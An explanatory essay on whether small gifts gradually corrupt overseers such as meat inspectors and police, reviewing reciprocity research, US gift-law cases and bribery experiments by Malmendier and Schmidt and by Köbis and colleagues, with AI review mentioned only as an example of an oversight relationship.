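# Do small favours escalate into collusion? Gifts, gradual corruption and the AI overseer

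## What is the slippery-slope claim about corruption?

The slippery-slope account of corruption holds that people usually become seriously corrupt through a series of small steps, each only slightly worse than the last. Many people believe this is how honest officials go wrong. Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption* gives the example of Bernie Madoff, whose $65 billion fraud began, by some accounts, with a few invented figures in client reports. The rival account holds that people enter serious corruption in a single step, when a good enough opportunity arises. The dispute matters wherever someone's job is to check on others, as in policing, food inspection, auditing, prisons and, more recently, the review of work done by AI systems.

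An inspector at a meat plant might be corrupted gradually or all at once. In the gradual version, the plant manager gives her a coffee on her first morning. Within a few months they are having lunch together at the plant's expense. After two years the manager lends her family a villa for a fortnight, and by then she is passing batches of meat that she would once have stopped. In the sudden version, she has received nothing from the plant when, on her first day, she is about to condemn a large batch. The manager offers her the villa if she will pass it, and she accepts.

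The inspector who began with coffee took the gradual route to serious corruption, through smaller steps, while the inspector who took the villa on day one took the abrupt route, with no smaller step first. Both routes occur in practice. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Cops Become Corrupt* reported that drug smugglers most often befriend an officer with a coffee or a cheap gift, later ask for a small illegal favour, and escalate from there. Less commonly, criminals whom drug agents have caught with millions in cash offer them the money outright.

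### The parties and what passes between them

The public wants clean meat but cannot inspect the plant, so it relies on an inspector. The public is the principal, the person or body on whose behalf someone does the checking. The inspector is the overseer (economists say "supervisor"), who checks and reports back. The plant is the agent, the party being checked. In a company, the owners are the principal, the auditor is the overseer and the managers are the agent. With AI, the developer is the principal, the employee who reviews an AI system's work is the overseer and the system is the agent.

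A favour is any small benefit or act of help. A favour that breaks no rule by itself is an accommodation, as when a plant moves a delivery so that its inspector can leave early. A gift is a benefit given with no stated return. Help and gifts can be hard to tell apart. In *United States v. Harry F. Seuss* (1973), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit considered a law that makes it a felony for a federal meat inspector to accept anything of value from the businesses under inspection. The court doubted that the law could be used to punish an inspector whose pen runs dry during a plant tour and who asks the meat processor for another.

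A bribe is a benefit that someone gives in exchange for a breach of duty. A sensible briber may leave the exchange unstated, which makes a bribe hard to tell from a gift, as Seuss's case shows. Colonial Provision, a meat company, had a policy of giving inspectors products on request. Seuss took meat from the company in 1967. He was not assigned to its plant then, but he had been two years earlier and had broken sampling rules while there. The court held that a jury could read the 1967 gift as payment for past acts or as an inducement to future ones. Prosecutors did not have to prove which, because the law covers a gift "given with any purpose or intent whatsoever".

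Collusion is an understanding, spoken or not, by which overseer and agent serve each other at the principal's expense. A bribe usually creates such an understanding, but one can form without a bribe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* entry describes a restaurant that gives police officers free hamburgers. One hamburger doesn't usually corrupt anybody, but a series of them might if the restaurant ends up with something like exclusive, round-the-clock police protection and the owner intended that. It would be hard to identify an officer who sold anything, but if the officers understand what the hamburgers are for, they and the owner are colluding against the rest of the town. Two people who fix a single public tender with a single bribe and never deal with each other again have also colluded. The encyclopedia counts that as corruption too, so repeated acts are common but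 not essential.

### Three claims in one metaphor

People who talk of a slippery slope may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

*Escalation* concerns the wrongdoer. After the inspector passes one doubtful batch, she finds the next one easier to pass, and her own offences grow. *Do Not Commit Evil Even if It is Small* (Ou, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a review of the psychological research, defines the slippery-slope effect similarly, as a tendency for a person's immoral acts to repeat and become more serious over time. One common explanation is moral disengagement, in which people excuse each small wrong to themselves, avoid self-blame, and so become prepared to do a wider range of things.

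*Tolerance* concerns whoever is watching. Suppose hygiene at the plant slips a little every month. The inspector would have closed the plant if she had seen today's floor on her first visit, but she compares it with last month's floor and lets it pass. This can happen even if she has never accepted anything from anyone. Jefferson's *Slippery Slope Arguments* (2014), an overview of the philosophical literature, borrows an example from the philosophers Bernard Williams and Nelson Goodman. The forger Han van Meegeren passed off increasingly poor paintings as Vermeers, and experts kept accepting them because they compared each new picture with a set of "Vermeers" that already included his earlier fakes. It became obvious how bad the fakes were only when someone removed them all from the set.

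*Cultivation* is the giver's tactic of building an overseer's goodwill in order to use it later. A plant manager who wants an inspector to accept the villa may do better to offer her coffee first. He loses little if she refuses and learns something about her if she accepts. She may also come to feel that she owes him something, since people tend to return benefits and think they ought to (reciprocity). Economists call it starting small, or gradualism, when two parties begin with low stakes and raise them as trust grows. This could help the manager even if the inspector's conscience never shifts, because she may have been willing to take bribes from the beginning and the coffee lets him find this out safely.

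The inspector's story can involve escalation, tolerance and cultivation all at once, which is probably why people rarely separate them, but research designs do. If people cheat more in the tenth round of a solitary game than in the first, that is evidence about escalation but not about tolerance or cultivation, because the game has no onlooker and no giver.

### Sequence and cause

Much of the traditional case for the gradual route comes from the histories of people who turned out to be corrupt. In *Becoming Bent*, Sherman (1985) used case studies of police to describe a typical career. It starts with free coffee and discount meals, moves on to bribes from businesses, pimps and gamblers for not enforcing the law, and ends with money from drug traffickers. Even if this is accurate and most corrupt officials did begin with small favours, it would not follow that the favours contributed to their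 later corruption.

In the strict sense, the slippery slope is a causal claim that a small step makes a later, larger one more likely than it would otherwise have been. A career history cannot show this, because it does not show what would have happened without the first step. Meeting the definition that Ou and colleagues use does not show it either, since a person's conduct can repeat and worsen for reasons unrelated to how it began.

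Corrupt officials can all have started with small gifts even if the gifts didn't corrupt them. Imagine 1,000 inspectors. A hundred are willing to take bribes. All of them accept coffee, and 20 are eventually offered a villa and take it. The other 900 would never take a villa, though 400 of them accept coffee. All 20 corrupt inspectors began with coffee. They make up 4 per cent of the 500 who accepted it, and none of the 500 who refused it became corrupt. An investigator would find this persuasive evidence that coffee leads to corruption. Yet those 20 would still have taken the villas if the department had banned coffee from the start.

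The result reverses if managers offer villas only to inspectors who have already accepted a coffee. A ban would then prevent all 20 cases, at least until the managers found another test, even though every inspector would be as willing to take bribes as before. The coffee matters here because managers learn from it who might accept a villa. So a slippery-slope effect can exist without anyone's character changing, and a study of only the overseer's psychology could miss it.

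Criminologists face the same problem with ordinary crime. *Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Nagin and Paternoster, 2000) reviews two explanations of why people who have offended before are more likely to offend again. Under population heterogeneity, people differ in some lasting trait, such as self-control, that produces both the early and the later offences. Under state dependence, which is the only one of the two that describes a slippery slope, offending itself causes more offending by weakening the constraints on a person and strengthening the incentives.

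Perhaps the closest parallel is the theory that marijuana is a "gateway" to harder drugs. According to a Boise State University page, the theory requires that marijuana use come before use of the harder drug, be associated with a higher probability of it, and be a cause of it. The data clearly show the order and the association. RAND's *Using Marijuana May Not Raise the Risk of Using Harder Drugs* (2003) describes a test of whether both could arise without a gateway effect. Researchers took survey answers from more than 58,000 US residents aged 12 to 25 and built a statistical model in which only the age of first opportunity, a general propensity to use drugs, and chance determined who tried which drugs. In the survey, 1.6 per cent of adolescents had tried hard drugs before marijuana. The model predicted 1.1 per cent, so marijuana came first even more consistently in the model than in the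 survey, although the model included no causal link between the drugs.

RAND cautioned that this does not disprove the gateway theory, and the same caution applies to corruption. But the exercise does show that opportunity and propensity alone can produce a strong sequence. Both probably affect officials. A new inspector tends to be offered coffee well before being offered a villa, and someone who would accept a villa is unlikely to refuse a coffee.

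A small step could also have no effect, or even protect against worse conduct. The eCampusOntario textbook *Ethics and the Pursuit of a Law Enforcement Career* reports the philosopher Hugh LaFollette's point that people may feel guilty about a minor wrong and reform. Experiments cited in U4's *The cognitive psychology of corruption* suggest that people will engage in severe corruption without first engaging in mild corruption.

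The gradual story may seem obvious partly because of how people judge character. *On the Highway to Hell* (Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro, 2023) reports four studies that asked participants about someone who had committed an immoral act. Participants thought the person was more likely to behave immorally after the act than before it, and more likely to commit more serious acts as time went on. They also expected the person's guilt to fade. The paper does not claim that these expectations are correct. If people expect escalation whenever they hear of a wrong, the popularity of the coffee story is poor evidence that it is true.

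### The slippery-slope argument

In ethics the phrase usually refers to a form of reasoning, which says that one should avoid an innocent act because of what may follow from it. Philosophers still disagree about its exact definition, as Stancu (2026), in *Where do slippery slopes live*, notes. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, offers a version that is clear enough to work with:

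1. Action x is, on the face of it, morally permissible.
2. If we do x, then circumstances y will probably come about through a series of small, analogous steps.
3. Circumstances y are immoral.
4. Therefore x is (probably) immoral.

If x is the coffee and y is the bought inspector, this is the familiar argument for forbidding police officers to accept free drinks. The slippery-slope effect appears only in step 2. Whether it exists is a factual question, and someone can accept that it does and still reject the conclusion. The coffee might raise the risk by a trivial amount, or an inspector who refuses every courtesy might get less cooperation from the people she deals with.

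Someone can also object to the coffee without believing that small favours lead to larger ones. LaFollette distinguishes slippery-slope arguments from consistency arguments, in which whatever reason excuses the coffee would also excuse the villa. He also distinguishes them from arguments about cumulative effects, in which many harmless acts add up to a harm, as when 10,000 people walk across the same grass. The hamburger restaurant fits the cumulative pattern rather well, because the town ends up with its police outside one business even if no officer moves on to anything worse.

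Jefferson makes a related distinction between empirical slippery-slope arguments, which predict what will happen, and logical ones, which claim that no principled difference separates the start from the end. The step-by-step logical version is invalid. Nobody can name the exact value at which hospitality becomes improper, but a coffee is still different from a holiday, just as a speed limit of 30 miles per hour is sensible even though 28 or 32 might have worked as well. Yet officials who cannot see where the line falls may cross it, and in that case the invalid argument can still describe their psychology and support a sound prediction. Jefferson also notes that people find the empirical argument most convincing when the first and last acts look alike to them, but they then already have a reason to object to the first act itself.

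### Why prevention depends on the route

If small favours do lead to large breaches, rules should cover the favours too. The law on meat inspectors does this, with a minimum of a year in prison for accepting a gift connected with the job. In *United States of America v. Robert Mullens* (1978), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld an inspector's conviction for accepting meat, hams, turkeys, a basket of fruit and $100. It reasoned that Congress could hold inspectors to a stricter standard than the people who give them gifts, because safe meat depends on the inspector's independent judgement.

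General rules for US federal employees are milder. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, doesn't count coffee and donuts as gifts unless they are part of a meal. Under the rules described in *Gifts From Outside Sources*, an older page from the US Office of Government Ethics, employees could accept gifts worth up to $20 each, but no more than $50 a year from one giver, a limit meant to stop small gifts from adding up.

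Such limits do little to stop a manager who starts by offering the villa, because his offer is already illegal and an inspector who accepts it knows that. A department that forbids coffee guards against the gradual route, but it remains exposed to the abrupt one if it lets one inspector rule alone on a million-dollar batch. Protection against the abrupt route has to focus on the decision itself, with a second signature on any ruling worth a great deal to the agent, a quick and safe way to report an offer, and an audit of the largest approvals.

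Rotating staff is a partial remedy. It can shorten relationships, but it cannot prevent an offer made on the first day, and it does not always end the relationship. Federal meat inspectors in the 1960s moved to a different plant every six months, yet Colonial was still giving meat to Seuss two years after his assignment there.

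## Why do small gifts create obligations?

A meat plant that gives its inspector a ham has no contract to enforce and nobody to complain to if she does nothing in return. The ham is worth giving only if she is likely to feel she owes the plant something. Anthropologists and sociologists described this feeling long before economists tried to measure it.

### The duty to repay

In 1922 the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski identified 80 forms of exchange among the Trobriand Islanders of the western Pacific and concluded that all rested on reciprocity. Two years later Marcel Mauss argued in *The Gift* that people in archaic societies had duties to give, accept and repay gifts. The duty to accept probably explains part of the power of small gifts. An inspector can turn down a villa without offending any reasonable person, but turning down a coffee seems rude, so she may accept it and end up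 obliged to someone from whom she wanted nothing.

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner (1960) called reciprocity a universal norm. On this view, people often internalise the norm and then repay favours even when nobody is pressing them and they have nothing more to gain. The economists Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), in *You Owe Me*, see signs of the norm in how people say thank you. An English speaker may say "much obliged", and a German speaker may use a phrase that literally means "I am bound to you".

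*Dynamic efficiency of gifting*, an essay on gifts and trust, argues that such customs can bring long-term benefits that a simple comparison of costs and values misses. They can look wasteful because most recipients would rather have cash than a present somebody else chose. The essay's argument seems right for neighbours and trading partners, who mostly repay each other from their own resources, but an overseer usually repays a gift with resources that belong to somebody else.

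The best-known experiment on the norm is by the psychologist Dennis Regan (1971). A student secretly working for Regan brought participants a soft drink they had not asked for, and later asked them to buy raffle tickets. Participants who received the drink bought nearly twice as many tickets as those who did not. They complied even if they disliked the student, so the drink did not work merely by making the student more likeable. Whatley and colleagues (1999) later compared how a favour affected public and private compliance. Malmendier and Schmidt cite those results as confirmation that people internalise the norm.

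### Gifts that nobody calls payments

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu added that the timing of the return matters. Someone who repays a gift at once, or with the same object, has more or less refused it, because the exchange now looks like a swap. A delay lets both parties treat the gift and the return as separate acts of generosity, although both know that a return is due. Neither can say so without spoiling the appearance of generosity. The delay also helps a briber. If the inspector receives a ham in March and passes a doubtful batch in June, she can tell herself that the two are unrelated, and a prosecutor will find it hard to prove otherwise.

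In China, personal networks known as guanxi operate on similar terms. According to Hennig-Schmidt and Geng (2014), members of a guanxi network must return the favours they receive, and they deal with a known set of people and expect to keep doing so indefinitely. The networks arose to secure trade, but an official who belongs to one may owe favours to the firms she regulates. A gift and a bribe can consist of the same goods, and the anthropologist Alan Smart, writing about guanxi in 1993, argued that people tell them apart largely by form. With a gift, the relationship comes first and its usefulness stays in the background. If it becomes obvious that only the material return matters, the gift has become a bribe. By that standard, a carton of cigarettes is probably a gift if it comes from a friend who visits every New Year, but probably a bribe if it comes from a stranger with an application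 pending.

Americans seem to distinguish gifts from bribes in a similar way. In *Factors influencing the perception of transactions as gifts or bribes*, an online experiment from 2025, 521 US participants judged eight hypothetical cases. They were more likely to see a bribe if the gift was valuable, if it was money, and if giver and recipient had a purely professional relationship. A coffee from a plant manager who has become a friend meets none of these conditions, so it may not look like a bribe even if the manager hopes to get something for it.

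Lambsdorff and Frank (2010), in *Bribing versus gift-giving*, found a reason for a briber not to call every payment a gift, even if gifts look better than bribes. In their experiment, some students played businesspeople who paid a public servant in the hope of a contract and chose whether to call the payment a gift or a bribe. The public servant could then report the payment, keep the money and do nothing, or deliver the contract. Finally, the businessperson could report the affair. If everyone cared only about money, public servants would keep the payment without delivering the contract, and nobody would report anything.

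Many businesspeople instead spent some of their own resources to punish public servants who took the money and failed to deliver, and public servants who expected this had a reason to deliver. The players most willing to punish were those who strongly preferred to call the payment a bribe and whose form then used that word. A payment called a gift carries less threat of punishment, so a briber who disguises a bribe this way loses some hold over the person who takes it. But vindictive people may prefer blunt language, in which case the word itself had less effect than the result suggests. Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt (2002), in *Neutral versus Loaded Instructions in a Bribery Experiment*, ran the same bribery game with instructions that used the language of bribery and with abstract ones, and found no significant difference in how people played. They suspected that players recognised a bribe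 from the structure of the game, whatever the wording.

### An experiment in which someone else pays

Regan's participants repaid the gift by buying raffle tickets with their own money. Learning about overseers requires an experiment in which people repay a gift at a third person's expense, and Malmendier and Schmidt designed one. Schmidt had been arguing about such gifts for years. In an interview for *You owe me* (2017), a summary published by the American Economic Association, he recalled that his father's employer sold fertilisers and pesticides to farmers, who left the choice of product to a cooperative's buyers. The company would put the buyers up in a Cologne hotel and entertain them during the carnival. This was legal, but Schmidt thought it was wrong.

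The economists' experiment, run with students in Munich, has the same structure. Each round involves a client, a decision maker who must buy one of two products for the client, and the two producers who sell them. In this report's terms, the client is the principal and the decision maker is the overseer. Each product is a lottery that pays the client one of two amounts with equal probability. The decision maker receives 20 tokens per round "for taking a decision that is in the best interest of the client", whichever product she buys. The producer she buys from earns 16 tokens and the other earns nothing.

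At the start of a round, one producer receives an extra token. He can keep it or pass it to the decision maker, who then gets two tokens and cannot refuse them. He chooses before seeing the products, so his gift contains no information about their quality. There are 20 rounds, with new anonymous partners in each, and in the main version neither the producers nor the client ever learn which product the decision maker bought. She therefore cannot be rewarded for returning the favour or punished for failing to.

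In four of the 20 rounds, the potential giver's product was worth two tokens more to the client, on average, than its rival. It was worth the same in six rounds, two tokens less in six, and six tokens less in four. No sensible buyer could prefer it in those last four rounds. In one of them, it paid 8 or 16 tokens while its rival paid 16 or 20.

Malmendier and Schmidt first ran a baseline version in which nobody could give gifts. Decision makers chose the clearly worse product less than 10 per cent of the time. Across all rounds, they chose the product of the producer who could give gifts in later versions in 34 per cent of cases. This figure was low because his product was usually no better than its rival and often worse.

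When gifts were possible, producers passed on the token in 71.5 per cent of cases, and decision makers who received it bought the giver's product 68 per cent of the time, twice the baseline rate. Almost 50 per cent bought it even when it was clearly worse. When a producer kept the token, decision makers bought his product only 21 per cent of the time. Even when his product was better, they bought it 56 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent in the baseline.

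The decision makers knew what they were doing. At the end, the experimenters paid them to estimate how often they had bought what the client would have wanted. Their average estimate was 64.0 per cent, almost exactly the true figure of 63.9. They thought other decision makers had done so only 57.9 per cent of the time.

In another version there was no client, and the decision maker bought the product for herself. Gifts still had some influence, and she chose the giver's product 55 per cent of the time after receiving one. But she chose it in fewer than 5 per cent of cases when it was clearly worse. People were much more willing to repay a gift when the client bore the cost.

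These figures come from the 2012 version of the paper, which had 356 participants. The published article had 740 and used more treatments. Its effects are in the same direction but mostly smaller. In the article's online appendix, Malmendier and Schmidt estimate that a gift raised the giver's share by 28.9 percentage points over the baseline, compared with about 34 in the earlier data. For the clearly worse product, the increase was 27.3 points, down from about 40. Withholding the gift lowered a producer's share by 15.1 points, slightly more than before. The overall difference between buying for a client and buying for oneself shrank to about 10 points and was no longer statistically significant, though for the clearly worse product it was still over 30.

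The published data also suggest that the gift's influence has a limit. A two-token gift could lead decision makers to choose a product worth six tokens less to the client than its rival, but apparently not one worth 16 tokens less. In some sessions the economists added rounds with the 16-token gap. Decision makers who had received the gift chose the giver's product in these rounds 36 percentage points less often than people in the baseline had chosen the potential giver's product when both products were equally good. That baseline share was only about 42 per cent in the 2012 data, so few gift recipients can have chosen the worse product.

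### Why the usual theories fail

Economists already had several theories of why people sacrifice money for others. Malmendier and Schmidt chose the payoffs so that none of those theories would predict that the gift had an effect.

In the simplest version, an altruist wants everyone else's total payoff to be as large as possible. Whichever product the decision maker buys, one producer gets 16 tokens and the other gets nothing, so the producers' combined payoff is fixed. Her choice does affect the client's payoff, and an altruist would therefore buy the better product whether or not she had received a gift.

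Inequality aversion is a dislike of being better or worse off than other people. The decision maker earns at least 20 tokens and nobody else can earn more, so she can reduce the inequality only by raising the others' payoffs. Again, the client's payoff is the only one she can raise overall. The gift makes her richer, which if anything gives her more reason to help the client.

Another theory is that people reward kind characters, but the gift was no sign of kindness because selfish producers also had reason to give it. The token is worth one and a sale is worth 16, so a selfish producer gains by giving the token away if this raises his chance of a sale by more than 6.25 percentage points. In the 2012 data, the chance of a sale was 47 points higher for producers who gave the token than for those who did not, so any selfish producer who understood this would have given it too.

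Intention-based reciprocity, the theory that people repay acts they believe were kindly meant, is harder to dismiss. It measures kindness by comparing what the producer gave with the midpoint of what he could have given. The decision maker ends up with 22 tokens if the producer gives and 20 if he doesn't, so the midpoint is 21 and the gift counts as kind by one token. The theory therefore allows an outcome in which producers give and decision makers reward them, though it also allows one in which nobody gives anything. It rules out a decision maker who receives the gift and thinks it was not kindly meant.

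Most decision makers reported that the producer wanted to influence them. On a scale from 1 (fully agree) to 6 (do not agree at all), they gave that statement an average of 1.42. They gave the statement that he wanted to be nice an average of 3.92, slightly on the side of disagreement. Producers described their own motives in much the same way. The gift influenced decisions even though both sides saw it as an attempt to buy them.

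Two other experiments suggest that giving a gift can itself create an obligation. Pan and Xiao's *It's not just the thought that counts* found that people favoured someone who had given them a gift over someone who had only intended to, even though this could hurt a third party. Chao (2015), a laboratory study of gifts from businesses, found that people returned a favour because the giver had meant to give it, even if the giver had an ulterior motive and the gift was of little use to them. The two results differ on how much an undelivered gift is worth, but in both, recipients didn't need to believe the giver was disinterested.

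"Obligation" may not be the right word for what recipients feel. Of the decision makers in the 2012 data who admitted that the gift had strongly influenced them, 67 per cent strongly agreed that they liked the giver better than the other producer, and 53 per cent that the giver deserved the sale. Only 20 per cent strongly agreed that they felt obliged to buy, though some may have been reluctant to admit it. If their answers are accurate, these people had warmed to someone they knew was trying to influence them. An overseer may find that warmth harder to notice in herself than a sense of obligation.

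### A model of the bond

Malmendier and Schmidt's own explanation is that a gift creates a bond between giver and recipient. They start from the ordinary assumption that people care to some degree about what others receive, and then let the degree depend on how the others behave. Person i's utility is

U_i = m_i + Σ (α_ij × m_j)

Here m_i is i's own payoff, m_j is the payoff of another person j, and α_ij is the weight that i places on j's payoff. The sum runs over everyone else in the game. If j's act leaves i better off than people expected, i places more weight on j's payoff from then on, and less if it leaves i worse off.

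In one round, the giver's product pays the client 8 or 16 tokens, an average of 12, and the rival's pays 16 or 20, an average of 18. Suppose the decision maker normally gives everyone else a weight of 0.5, and the gift raises the giver's weight to 0.75. She has 22 tokens, including the gift.

- If she buys from the giver, her utility is 22 + (0.75 × 16) + (0.5 × 12) = 40.
- If she buys from the rival, it is 22 + (0.5 × 16) + (0.5 × 18) = 39.

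So she buys the worse product. Without the gift, she would have 20 tokens and weigh everyone equally, and the totals would be 34 for the giver's product and 37 for the rival's.

If the gift multiplies the giver's weight by k, and his product is worth Δ tokens less to the client, the decision maker buys it when k is greater than 1 + Δ/16. So k must exceed 1.375 for a loss of six tokens and 2 for a loss of 16. The higher threshold fits the very low share of decision makers who chose the giver's product when it was 16 tokens worse.

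The same decision maker would buy from the rival if she were buying for herself. She would then receive the average of 12 or 18 tokens in full, whereas she counted only half of it when buying for the client. Buying from the giver would be worth 12 + 2 + (0.75 × 16) = 26 to her, and buying from the rival 18 + 2 + (0.5 × 16) = 28. She is equally fond of the giver in both cases, but she favours him only when the client bears the loss.

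The model also accounts for how decision makers treat producers who kept the token. A decision maker who had hoped for two tokens and got none cares less about that producer. Even if his product is two tokens better than its rival, she will refuse it if the weight she gives him falls below seven-eighths of its normal level.

Malmendier and Schmidt built the model after seeing the results it explains, so its fit is only modest evidence for it. *Reciprocity and gift exchange in markets for credence goods* (Kandul, Lanz and Reins, 2023) provides a harder test. It studied markets in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a mechanic often does. When buyers withheld a gift that sellers expected, sellers were less likely to act in the buyers' interest, as the model would predict. But a gift that sellers did not expect had no effect, although a surprise gift should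 strengthen the bond most. These markets had no third party, but the result suggests that disappointment may affect behaviour more than gratitude does. If so, a supplier who has brought an inspector coffee every morning for a year might lose more by stopping than he would gain by bringing another cup.

### Disclosure, larger gifts and a share of the profits

Rules on gifts usually either limit their size or require officials to disclose them. Malmendier and Schmidt tested both approaches in the laboratory, and also let clients offer an incentive of their own. The table gives the published estimates of how many percentage points more often decision makers chose a giver's product than in the baseline.

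| Version of the experiment | All products | Clearly worse product |
|---|---|---|
| Two-token gift | +28.9 | +27.3 |
| No client, decision maker buys for herself | +18.7 | −6.3 |
| Gift and choice disclosed to client | +22.3 | +7.0 |
| Gift three times as large | +15.9 | +10.8 |
| Client shares profits | +24.6 | +1.5 |
| Client could share profits but does not | +38.8 | +56.4 |

Under disclosure, the client saw who could give a gift, whether he gave it and what the decision maker bought, but could do nothing about it. In the 2012 data, decision makers still bought from the giver 65 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent without disclosure. The published difference of 6.6 points is not statistically significant either. When the giver's product was clearly worse, disclosure reduced his share by about 20 points, which narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.056). The 2012 data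 show a similar drop, from about 50 to 25 per cent. Disclosure may well discourage flagrant favouritism but not the milder kind. The 2012 abstract states that disclosure and size limits "are not effective", whereas the abstract of the published version, *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017), states only that they "may be ineffective".

Surprisingly, larger gifts seemed to influence decision makers less. In 2012, decision makers favoured the giver in 50 per cent of cases when the gift was worth six tokens, compared with 68 per cent when it was worth two. In the published data, the large gift was 13 points less effective than the small one. This is weak evidence that larger gifts are less effective (p = 0.099), but it gives no support to the idea that influence rises in proportion to value.

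Malmendier and Schmidt explain it by expectations. Producers passed on the large gift 92 per cent of the time, so it was hardly a surprise, but they passed on the small one only 71.5 per cent of the time. The explanation is weaker if one measures surprise in tokens. A decision maker who correctly expected these rates would get 0.57 tokens more than expected when the small gift came and 0.47 more when the large one did, which is a small difference. Malmendier and Schmidt also suggest that a large gift makes the attempt at influence too obvious and that some people resist it. The questionnaire answers fit this rather well, since recipients of large gifts were less likely to admit that the gift had influenced them, and those who did admit it reported a worse conscience.

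Giving the decision maker a share of the client's profits had the clearest effect. Clients could offer her 10 per cent of their profits, at a cost to themselves of 5 per cent. When they did, a gift no longer made her more likely to buy the clearly worse product. But in the 2012 data only about a quarter of clients made the offer, and many decision makers resented not receiving it. Two-thirds of those who received a gift but no profit share bought the clearly worse product, a higher proportion than when profit sharing was not possible.

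### From one gift to many

In the career histories of corrupt officials, those who accept coffee may have been corruptible to begin with. The Munich experiment avoids this problem because producers did not know whom they were giving to and recipients could not refuse, so neither side could select the other. The change in people's behaviour therefore came from the gifts themselves. Real overseers can refuse, however, and those who would refuse may be the ones a gift would influence least.

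The experiment does not show that small gifts escalate. Partners changed every round, so no producer could follow a small gift with a larger one or ask for a worse breach the next time. If anything, the results show that escalation is not always necessary, because one small gift from a stranger was enough to make many people buy a product they knew to be bad for the client. Among decision makers who had received a gift, the tendency to favour the giver also showed no significant trend over the 20 rounds.

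Outside the laboratory the results are mixed. *Hidden Persuaders* describes a field experiment in which sales agents for a multinational company visited 220 shops, and some began the negotiation by handing over six toothpaste samples that had cost less than $10. On average these agents sold more than twice as much. The effect was largest when they dealt with store managers, though this comes from an exploratory analysis. But Friedrich and Essl's *On the effectiveness of gifts to initiate business relations* found no significant effect when a Swiss start-up sent restaurants chocolate or cash with a letter inviting them to join a scheme for reusable takeaway dishes. One possible reason for the difference is that a letter is easier to ignore than a person standing in the shop.

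Results from studies of employees vary just as much. Kessler reviews cases in which gifts in kind made people work harder when cash did not, others in which the effect soon wore off, and several with no effect. DellaVigna, List and colleagues found that gifts from an employer did not make workers more productive but did lead them to do extra work. A small gift can evidently have a large effect, but a giver could not rely on it.

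The closest evidence of escalation comes from a study of snack sellers. In *Immaterial and monetary gifts in economic transactions*, Kirchler and Palan sent buyers to purchase ice cream and kebab wraps repeatedly, and either compliment or tip the seller before the food was prepared. These buyers got heavier portions than ordinary customers. Tips had the larger effect, but it stayed the same from visit to visit, while the effect of compliments grew. If overseers respond as snack sellers do, regular friendliness could bring better treatment over time even if the giver does no more than before. But the sellers only gave more of the same small favour, and the buyers never asked them for anything worse.

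## Do people bribe more readily in one leap or by steps?

Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, compared the gradual and abrupt routes directly, which the Munich experiment could not do. Some people could pay a large bribe at once, and others could work up to it from a small one. In all four experiments, people were more likely to pay the large bribe if they could do so at once. This is probably the best-known evidence against the slippery slope. However, it concerns people who give bribes, and what it shows depends on how one counts those who refuse the first step.

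### The auction game

In the first experiment, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding against a rival for public contracts. In each of five rounds, the contract was worth $120,000 and each company had a budget of $50,000. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a ‘Golden Opportunity’ to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, a public official awarded the contract to the higher bidder, or split it if the bids were equal. A computer program played both the rival and the official.

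Companies keep whatever they don't bid, so a player does best by narrowly outbidding the rival. If both players reason this way, they end up bidding the full $50,000 and getting $60,000 each. A player who bribes the official wins the tie and gets the whole $120,000.

The severe bribe was a private holiday for the official, which won the player every tie. The minor bribe was a banquet, which won only some of them. The Association for Psychological Science puts the banquet's advantage at a quarter of later rounds, but Scientific American, in an article that Köbis and Van Lange co-wrote, puts it at half of later ties. Half is probably right. It is also the figure in the paper that introduced the game, by Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2015), in *Who Doesn’t?*

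The researchers randomly assigned each student to either the abrupt route, where she could give the holiday straight away, or the gradual route, where she could give the banquet first and add the holiday later. Both routes cost the same in total.

Jacobs reports in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* that the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher on the abrupt route. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't, so this does not mean that 4.82 times as many people gave the holiday. If 60 per cent had given it on the abrupt route, for example, the odds would be 60 to 40, or 1.5. With a ratio of 4.82, about 24 per cent would have given it on the gradual route.

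The second experiment added a condition in which the second bribe was milder than the first. In the third, players earned real money in proportion to their winning bids. The fourth raised the stakes and had real participants in every role. One of these repeats was larger and run online. The abrupt route produced more severe bribery each time, so the result does not depend on imaginary money or a computerised official.

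### Why one large bribe might be easier

Köbis and colleagues suggest that a single severe act is easier to excuse than two acts. People want the money but also want to think of themselves as decent. Someone who gives only a holiday can tell herself it was a one-off. Someone who has already given a banquet has to excuse herself a second time, and can no longer call the bribe an exception. Moral disengagement predicts the opposite, because on that theory the first excuse makes the second easier.

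Köbis and colleagues found that people's moral judgements of the acts could not explain the difference between the routes, as they might have if the holiday had seemed less wrong to those who could give it at once. Participants consistently rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery, so people evidently gave the holiday knowing that it was the worse thing to do. That doesn't show that they found one bribe easier to excuse than two. Scientific American acknowledges that the reason is still unknown, and offers another possible explanation, that a golden opportunity makes people feel they are finally getting what they deserve.

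Köbis and colleagues also kept the payoffs constant, and they conclude that money cannot explain the difference either. This is less convincing, because the holiday can add less for a player who has already given a banquet, even if the total payoffs are equal. Suppose a player expects to tie with her rival in all five rounds. Leaving aside the price of the bribes, the holiday is worth $300,000 to her if she has given nothing so far, since it turns five payments of $60,000 into five of $120,000. If a banquet already wins her half of the ties, the holiday adds only $150,000 on average.

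Suppose her scruples are strong enough that she would give the holiday only for a gain of $200,000 or more. She gives it on the abrupt route, but on the gradual route she stops at the banquet. She may find a second bribe no harder to excuse than a first, but she has less to gain from it. The holiday's price is also lower by then, which gives her more reason to go ahead, but her scruples about it need not have shrunk with the price.

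### The arithmetic of steps

There is an even simpler reason why the abrupt route might win. A route with two decisions gives people two chances to stop.

In an invented example, 100 people can give the holiday directly, and 60 do. Another 100 must give the banquet first. Fifty of them do, and 40 of those 50 go on to give the holiday. More people therefore give the holiday by the abrupt route, even though 80 per cent of those who start the gradual route finish it.

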